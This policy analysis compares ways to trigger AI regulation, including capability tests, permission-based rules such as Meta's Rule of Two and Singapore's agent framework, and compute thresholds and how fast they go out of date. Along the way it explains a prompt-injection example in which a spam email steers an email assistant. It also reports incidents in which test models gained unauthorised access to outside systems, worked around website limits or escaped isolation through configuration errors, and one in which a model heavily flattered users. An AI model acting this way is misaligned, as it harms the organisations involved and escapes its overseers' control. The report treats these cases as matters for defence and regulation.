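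Vague wording does the most harm when a penalty depends on it. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, but the state would struggle to prove that a model could cause harm at "severe scale" if the developer denied it. Regulators could keep the broad definition and presume that a model meets it if, for example, the model breaks into 14 of 20 simulated networks. The developer would then have to show otherwise. The EU already bases a similar presumption on compute, but a hacking score would measure the danger more directly.

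### A secret threshold

The tests behind the NSA's threshold are classified. The threshold may be precise, but a developer can't run the tests itself, so it can't tell a year ahead whether its next model will qualify or when customers will get it. Small companies may suffer most, since taking part requires staff with security clearances, which Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider whether they have. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. If officials designated one company's model and passed over a rival's equally capable one, outsiders would have no scores to compare.

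Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity aims in isolation. There are also decent reasons to keep the test secret. Its tasks might reveal unrepaired flaws in real systems, and developers who had the questions could train a model to fail them while it stayed just as good at hacking.

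The order eases the problem for developers by letting them ask about a model before it is finished and letting officials share their assessments. A cautious company can add 30 days to its schedule, as Levi and colleagues suggest. That solves much of the planning problem for a large developer but does not help the public.

The arguments for secrecy apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact threshold, but much less to the rest of the framework. Schools publish a syllabus without publishing next year's exam. The administration could likewise publish, without helping hackers much, the kinds of skill it tests, the procedure for challenging a result, the number of models designated each year and the average length of a review.

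### Tests that come after training

Heim and Koessler point out that capability tests come too late to help developers decide how well to guard a model from the start of training, so someone might steal it before anyone discovers it is dangerous.

But developers can test a model before training ends. Google can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, calls for containing models in isolated environments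 while they are still in research.

If Larkspur tests every two weeks, a model could still gain a dangerous skill the day after a test and go without the matching safeguards for 13 days. A safety margin covers this if progress is steady, but not if the skill appears suddenly. Larkspur could avoid most of the danger by protecting every large training run as if the next test would find a dangerous skill. To require that of all developers, a regulator would need to know which runs are large before they begin, and a compute threshold can identify them better than a capability test can.

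## The case for rules based on what a system is allowed to do

A capability test measures what a model could do if given suitable tools. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for what it could do "with the right tools and access". Astra can attempt a cyberattack itself if it can run code and reach the internet, but without tools it can only write text for somebody else to act on. Supporters of affordance triggers therefore want rules to depend on what an operator lets a system do, such as run code, go online, spend money or use passwords, regardless of which model the system runs on.

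Permissions can also cap the damage from a poor model. If an accounting agent can pay at most 50 invoices a day, and at most $200 on each, its mistaken payments cannot exceed $10,000 a day, however capable the model is. The operator knows these limits before switching the agent on, without laboratory tests.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a short rule of this kind for people who build agents. It deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent obeys them. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all large language models, so the rule assumes that some attacks will fool the model and limits what the attacker can gain. It concerns three properties:

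- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things outside itself or communicate externally

An agent may have any two of these in one session, the period in which the model keeps the same text in its working memory. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

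Meta allows any two because the worst attacks need all three. An agent without A never reads the attacker's text, one without B has no access to anything worth stealing, and one without C may obey the attacker but can't send or alter anything.

An email assistant might read all incoming mail, including spam (A), and search the user's old messages (B). It lacks C if it only drafts replies and sends nothing until the user approves it. If a spam message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the assistant may draft that email, but an attentive user will see the strange address and delete the draft.

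The operator then lets the assistant run code, so that it can analyse spreadsheets that arrive as attachments. The model is the same, and it still can't send an email without approval. If the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no network connection, it can't affect anything outside, and the assistant still has only A and B. If the code can reach the internet, the same spam message could lead the assistant to upload the bank statements without sending an email. The assistant then has all three properties, and the operator has to add supervision or remove one of them.

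| Version of the email assistant | A | B | C | Result under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies for the user to approve | Yes | Yes | No | May work alone up to the point of sending |
| Also runs code in a sealed sandbox | Yes | Yes | No | The same |
| Runs code with internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval or another reliable check |
| Runs code with internet access, but reads only mail from trusted senders | No | Yes | Yes | May work alone |
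| Runs code with internet access, but on a test account with no private mail | Yes | No | Yes | May work alone |

Sealing the sandbox is probably the best fix. Most people can judge whether an email should go to a particular address, but far fewer can judge a page of code. Meta cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

The rule protects against hijacking and very little else. Meta's examples include an internal coding agent that has B and C, reads only trusted material, and is allowed to change a company's live systems without asking anyone. If the model misunderstands its task, it could delete a database with no attacker involved, and the rule would have allowed it. Meta says developers need other protections against agents' mistakes and excessive privileges.

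### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government has published broader guidance that also covers mistakes. Its digital development ministry (MDDI) announced the framework in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued an expanded version in May. The framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

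IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also write to it. Autonomy is how much freedom the agent has to decide how to reach a goal. A company can therefore give an agent powerful tools and still make it follow a fixed procedure, or let it plan freely with tools that can do little harm.

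IMDA advises organisations to give each agent only the tools and data its task requires. A coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation, for example, may not need to search the whole web. Permissions should normally expire with the task or session, and employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA also prefers technical barriers to instructions, such as making a payment tool unavailable to an agent rather than telling the agent not to use it. A person should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as permanently deleting data, before the agent takes them.

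This is more complete than the Rule of Two but less precise, because each organisation decides which actions are serious enough to need approval. One of IMDA's case studies shows how hard that can be. Dayos, a business software company, lets an agent handle about 60 percent of its internal IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer has to approve it. Engineers handle the remaining 10 percent themselves. Dayos puts "access requests" in the automatic group and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, and the line between them isn't obvious. The case study shows that a company can run such a system, but it doesn't show how safe the system is because it gives no error rate for any of the groups.

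### The laboratories' rules on internet access

AI companies adopted stricter rules in 2026 on what their own models are allowed to do, after some of those models acted on real systems without authorisation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. In all four, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 records of test runs, and found the fourth in August when it checked records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found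 no other case as serious.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. It also blames the models, which discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. The Rule of Two offers little help with an agent like this, because the agent hasn't been hijacked. A test model with an open connection and no private data starts with only two of the rule's three properties: it can process untrusted input, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule would therefore let it work without human supervision.

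Under the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), hacking tests now run without internet access by default, and testers should check the configuration before every evaluation. Tests that need a connection can be exempt, but for unreleased models Anthropic first works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

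*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The change followed a review that found Claude submitting real forms and working around restrictions on websites. Anthropic judged these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents and their effects minimal (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Some of the actions occurred during internal use, which a rule about evaluations doesn't cover.

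In July, after its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI temporarily paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It allowed runs to resume as they met new security requirements. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company said in October it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training. OpenAI regards this as the most responsible course for now, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and security, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

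These bans on live internet access are much easier to apply than a capability level that depends on words like "severe" and "sufficient", since a training run either has a live connection or it doesn't. But they also have drawbacks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards as a whole, though it didn't say how much came from restricting internet access.

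### When the permissions are wrong

Critics can fairly object that a rule about permissions fails if the operator is wrong about which permissions a system has. Anthropic's tests, for example, were already supposed to be offline. An operator who believes an agent is offline has no reason to add the safeguards an online agent would need.

Part of the answer is to define the trigger by what a system can reach, whatever its operator intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws a similar distinction for businesses, noting that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. A rule based on actual access would have covered the misconfigured tests, although somebody would still have had to notice the open connection. Anthropic admits it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It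 has since added a monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets online.

Careful configuration would not have prevented every incident. Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the model was deliberately given internet access. The case supports an affordance trigger, because the decision to connect the model was a clear point at which a rule could have required closer supervision.

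A harder problem is that a capable model may obtain access that nobody gave it. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access from an environment meant to prevent it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Its system now pauses a run automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the real internet, but the company concedes that it can't guarantee isolation against more capable models, 凤凰网 reports. Because a strong model may get past a barrier that contains a weaker one, an operator needs to know something about a model's abilities to judge how much protection a permission limit gives.

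OpenAI has a rule based on both a model's capability and its access to tools. Since August it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Limiting the rule to capable models with tools avoids that extra computation where the danger is probably small.

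### Permissions that change and spread

An agent's permissions can change several times in an hour, which makes them an awkward basis for a legal duty. An inspector who checks an agent may know little about what it can do the next day. IMDA notes that current authorisation systems usually grant fixed permissions, whereas agents in complicated settings need permissions that vary with the task and the risk.

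However, software can apply a rule at the moment of each action. Meta suggests labeling tools with which of the three properties they involve, so that the agent's software can determine whether to proceed, stop or ask a person. Meta also lets an agent change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It can't switch back, because anything an attacker planted on the web page may still be in its working memory.

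A law could avoid constant inspection by counting the widest permissions an agent can get without a new human decision. A travel-booking agent that starts each day with no budget but can give itself $5,000 would count as able to spend $5,000.

Larkspur, the developer in the invented example, can't know which tools Brightwater will connect to its model, so the natural choice is for the rule to bind whoever grants the permission. IMDA takes this view of organisations that deploy agents, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing out responsibility, but the principle is sensible, since a developer can't revoke a password that a customer has given to an agent.

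Enforcement is the weak point of these rules because any business or hobbyist can deploy an agent, whereas the United States has perhaps ten frontier developers. Regulators could reach many of these deployers indirectly through safer default settings, which would protect even people who never read a government framework. IMDA warns that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram, has permissive default settings.

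Nearly every useful agent now reads outside material, handles private data and takes actions, so a trigger as broad as "can use tools" would cover almost all of them and wouldn't help a regulator decide which to examine. This objection seems the most likely to grow. Even the Rule of Two fits some popular uses badly, such as Meta's example of background agents, for which stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. Approval also becomes less useful as requests increase, because a reviewer who clears 300 in an hour spends 12 seconds on each, on average. IMDA suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent, which would at least help detect when they had stopped reading the requests.

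Narrower triggers would help more. A rule could apply to payments above a set amount, permanent deletion of data or changes to security settings, and exempt agents that only read and summarise. Companies would keep most of the convenience of agents, and reviewers would have fewer requests to consider.

### Permissions and sectors

Affordance rules differ from rules about sectors, such as hiring, lending or medicine, though the two are easy to confuse. Software that ranks job applicants may have no tools at all, because a manager reads the ranking and acts on it. A hiring rule would cover this software and an affordance rule would not, even though its errors could keep people from getting jobs. An affordance rule would cover an agent that runs a chess club's bank account, because the agent can empty it, but lawmakers are unlikely to have listed a sector that includes chess clubs.

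Sector rules are better for harms, including discrimination, that come from people relying on bad judgments. Affordance rules suit general assistants, which may use the same passwords to help with a tax return and a medical appointment. IMDA lists an agent's field of work and its access to data and outside systems as separate factors in assessing risk.

A drafter can list the actions that trigger a rule without mentioning any industry, but will usually need some knowledge of the industry to decide which are dangerous. Permission to edit a file matters much more if the file is a patient's prescription than if it is a shopping list, and property B in Meta's rule requires someone to decide which data and systems are sensitive.

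## Does a trigger survive the next model version?

A hospital that lets an agent edit prescriptions faces much the same kind of risk whichever model the agent uses. An affordance trigger therefore rarely needs rewriting when a better model comes out, although the stronger model may do more with the same permission. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

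### How a compute threshold decays

Suppose a dangerous ability takes T FLOP of training today, and developers become g times more efficient each year. After t years the same ability takes

T / g^t

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A fall from T to a lower figure L takes log(T/L) / log(g) years, so a tenfold fall at g = 3 takes log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years. A law that still set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would by then miss models that had the ability but used only a tenth as much compute.

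The value of 3 comes from older research, which put the yearly gain at 2.83, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Several newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They found yearly gains from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but call this result quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

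| Yearly gain (g) | Where the figure comes from | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | Older research, rounded | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, goes slightly beyond the table. Its weighted average is 60× per year, though its median is 16×.

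The estimates differ this much because companies seldom publish their training compute and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which leaves few models to compare over a long period. Some researchers also assume that every laboratory is equally efficient at a given time. One of them, who wrote Epoch AI's article, made that assumption in an earlier paper and accepts that dropping it might make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, the stage that has produced reasoning models.

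Some of the gain comes from better data, including text generated by stronger models, and from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation can weaken a compute threshold even without better algorithms, because the EU doesn't count the teacher's training toward the student's total.

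*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to expect slower decay. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If later advances follow this pattern, the formula overstates how soon very small runs will become dangerous. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold.

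A legislature can respond by lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says it must do so if dangerous models become possible below the threshold. But a legislature can't keep lowering it forever, because it would eventually cover runs so small that no regulator could inspect them all. At g = 3, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over eight years, and at g = 10 in four. A single H100 chip could do that much computation in about 290 days, at a cost of around $14,000.

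### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. Models below that figure included ones that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. So counting reinforcement learning, as California does, would not bring these models above 10^26 FLOP.

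Anthropic had expected its models to cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In early 2025 it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained with less compute than that but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note published by Willison (2025). Its models then improved greatly while most of them stayed under the threshold, which is hard to explain unless efficiency was rising fast.

A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP needs no transparency report under SB 53, even if it is better at hacking than any other model or person. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, and duties such as protecting whistleblowers still apply.

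The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the threshold in Anthropic's federal proposal. If leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks says, Congress could raise the threshold to 10^26 and still comfortably cover them all. But by McCandlish's figure, that threshold would miss most of the year's Claude models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

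Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations makes up for about two years of progress if algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), but only one year if they become ten times as efficient (g = 10). McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, which would raise g. He therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

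### More models above the line

Developers have also been making their largest training runs bigger, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, estimates that compute for the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, alongside efficiency gains of two- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the largest run grows tenfold in less than a year and a half.

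When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By June 2025, Epoch AI had already identified over 30 publicly announced models at the EU's lower threshold, according to Longterm Wiki. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

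Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count today, because most of the companies keep their training compute secret. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's, so forecasts based on outside estimates may be too high.

A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Suppose the largest training run in some year uses 10^26 FLOP and produces the first model that can plan a biological attack. Two years later, with compute growing fivefold a year and g = 3, the largest run uses 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, while training a model that can plan the attack takes only 1.1 × 10^25. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10^26 to cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest, but lower it to 1.1 × 10^25 to cover every model that could plan the attack. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than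 20, and the gap keeps growing.

Much of the dispute over updating comes from this difference in purpose. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the category to stay small because it thinks risk frameworks and audits waste money when a developer's model poses no catastrophic risk. *The Closing Window* bases its threshold on what a dangerous model needs, so its threshold is lower. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

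Bertuzzi reports that, as of April, the European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. He describes the threshold as based on the technology of two and a half years earlier, and sees a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. Raising the threshold would spare developers of ordinary models some paperwork. But negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and after three years of progress at g = 3, what took 10^25 FLOP then takes about 4 × 10^23 now. At g = 10 it takes 10^22, below even the figure the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model.

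The case for leaving the EU's threshold unchanged looks stronger. A developer whose model is weak can already argue for an exception, but a dangerous model below the threshold escapes unless an official notices it. If notifications become a burden, the Commission could decide easy exceptions faster.

### Spending limits, capability tests and loss

A fixed spending threshold decays too, and slightly faster, because hardware also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computation per dollar at a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with g = 3, this means the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. If a dangerous ability takes a $1 billion training run to produce today, about $66 million will be enough in two years.

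A spending threshold still serves its supporters' purpose of covering the leading developers as models change. Those companies have to keep spending heavily to stay ahead, so efficiency gains don't take them below the threshold. Over time, it becomes less effective only at covering smaller companies whose models have caught up with last year's best.

Capability triggers avoid this decay, but their tests become too easy as models improve. Ho and colleagues found that most benchmarks "saturate within years or even months", meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Larkspur's trigger of 14 simulated networks out of 20 would still work after that, since a model that breaks into all 20 has clearly met it. But Larkspur could not use the test to determine whether its next model had reached a higher level, such as OpenAI's Critical, and would need harder networks.

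The danger that a given score indicates can also change. Once water companies have fixed the flaws that the simulated networks reproduce, a model that breaks into 14 of those networks may threaten nobody. The same score becomes more worrying if utilities connect more of their pumps to the internet. Someone therefore has to review the trigger level even when no new model has come out.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability. Laboratories would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient training method lowers the loss (the model predicts text better) at the same compute, so such methods would not weaken a limit on loss the way they weaken a compute threshold.

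Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Two models could have the same pretraining loss even if one had since learned to write software or solve scientific problems far better. A law that used loss alone would miss the stage of training where developers have recently been adding the most compute. Laboratories would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

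### What counts as a new model

If a duty applies to each new model, officials need a way to distinguish a new model from an update. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat anything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Larkspur could therefore update Kestrel every week and still have only one model. Its duties for that model would continue through each update.

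Under the guidelines, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the earlier example of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25, which would cost about $17 million at the prices used above. Since fine-tuning has usually taken around 1 percent of the original compute, very few companies will come near the limit. A customer could train away a model's refusals to help with hacking for a tiny fraction of that sum without becoming a provider.

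The limit is also much lower for those who modify efficient models. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modification costing around $1.4 million would exceed a third of that. Like the main threshold, the test weakens over time. At g = 3, an improvement that takes a third of the original compute today will take a twenty-seventh in two years.

SB 53 sets no such fraction. Developers must publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The act doesn't define "substantially", so the developer is the first to judge whether a modification qualifies. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision and the other differences from California's definition.

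Small updates can matter a lot. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users so much, even when they described harmful plans, that the company withdrew it within days. It would surely have counted as the same model under a one-third test, and a test of hacking or biology would probably have shown no difference. California's vaguer wording could cover the change, but only if someone decided that the excessive flattery made it a substantial modification.

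Drafters of named listings also have to account for new versions, and they do so with successor clauses like those in the US bans on DeepSeek. A ban on R1 alone would have become nearly useless when the company released its next model. Naming the vendor covers its own later releases, but may not cover models that other companies build from its weights.

A listing can also last too long. A vendor that fixes its data practices stays on a list until an official removes it, whereas a model that loses a dangerous ability stops meeting a capability trigger at its next test. Governments could reduce this problem by setting a review date for each ban, or by tying the ban to the vendor's conduct, as South Korea did.

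### Who may move the line

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, so Parliament and the national governments don't have to pass a new law. They have three months to object, and may extend that by another three. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment.

With each bill, California's lawmakers gave officials less power to update the definitions that determine who or what is covered. Under SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, a state agency would have issued regulations every year to update the definition of a covered model, subject to a board's approval, according to LegiPlex. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report when they narrowed the bill,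 according to a later Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

This protects developers from officials moving the threshold to catch a particular company, but it is slow. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators adopted its advice that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by another factor of 3, or by a factor of 10 according to Epoch AI's best guess.

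In November 2026, California officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and the power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The exact threshold would matter less if all companies had to meet standards, but someone would still have to decide which companies need the most demanding tests.

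Lawmakers can avoid these delays with a threshold that adjusts automatically. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, because there was little point in restricting exports of a model weaker than one anyone could download. Each better open-weight release would have shrunk the controlled group without official action. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody learned how well the automatic adjustment worked.

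A weakness of this design is that one careless developer, in any country, could have freed every closed model of equal or lesser power from control by releasing a dangerous open model. That makes some sense for exports, where the damage is already done once the weights are public, but much less for a duty to test models or report incidents. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which also changes as the best models improve, has a similar flaw.

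A bill that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026 would regulate AI laboratories by rank. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to AI that improves itself, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A trigger based on rank never goes out of date, and the number of regulated companies can't grow. But the bill would cover five laboratories whether two or ten are dangerous, and a company could leave the group only because a competitor sped up.

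The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress instead direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with AI developers, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would stay current better than any fixed number. But the developers the office consults could argue for a definition that leaves them out, so the office should at least publish their advice.

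Uncertainty about g makes it impractical to write the decay formula into law and lower the compute threshold automatically each year. Starting from 10^26, the next year's threshold would be 5 × 10^25 if g is 2 and 2 × 10^24 if g is 50. It would be safer for officials to lower the threshold when sample tests of smaller models find dangerous ones, with enough notice for developers to plan their next training runs.

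### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Companies can update their own safety frameworks far faster than a legislature can amend a law, and the leading developers have done so repeatedly:

| Date | Company | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Added recommended security levels for model weights and an approach to models that might deceive their overseers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reduced four risk levels to two, stopped tracking persuasion as a category, and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
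| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the kinds of insider threat that its security standard had to withstand |
| September 2025 | Google | Added a level for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready |

Some of these revisions filled gaps. The risk that models might deceive their overseers was fairly speculative when companies wrote their first frameworks, and a law that fixed the 2023 categories would have left it out. OpenAI tightened its rules on monitoring and internet access in 2026, within months of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and few legislatures could have responded that quickly.

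The table also shows why outsiders can't rely on a framework to mean the same thing a year later. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories five months before Google added manipulation, so the two companies moved in opposite directions on much the same risk. Anthropic relaxed a requirement of its standard in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The company may have had good technical reasons, but the timing invites the suspicion that it could not have met the original requirement. Dropping the pledge to stop training was a larger retreat. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, it would leave the frontier to less careful competitors, but that is an argument for common rules at least as much as for weaker promises.

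SB 53 puts few limits on these revisions. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons. The state can penalise the developer for violating its framework, but not for weakening it beforehand. Legislators could close most of that gap by applying the old version to any model whose training began before the change. Developers could still correct a poorly set capability threshold for future models, but would gain little from changing one to exempt a finished model that had reached it.

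## How each kind of trigger is evaded

A company may be able to get around a rule in three ways. It can redesign its product so that the rule no longer applies, which is usually legal. It can conceal the fact that would trigger the rule, which is usually illegal. Or it can move the activity to somebody the rule doesn't cover, which may or may not be legal. For example, if a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a company could use less compute, report a false total, or pay a company in another country to do the training.

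Redesign can mean that the rule has worked. If Larkspur's smaller model really is less dangerous, regulators have got what they wanted. The rule fails when a company reduces whatever the rule measures but keeps what made the product dangerous. Both have happened under US export controls on AI chips, which are the best-documented case of a technical threshold because Nvidia, the main manufacturer, publishes its chips' specifications.

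### Chips designed to fit the threshold

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). It also had to have a processing score of at least 4,800. That score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

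The older A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its link cut to 400 GB/s. It later turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way. Both new chips kept their full TPP but did not meet the link-speed condition, so they needed no licence.

A slower link matters because large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS concluded that chips with slower links could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek used H800s to train its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

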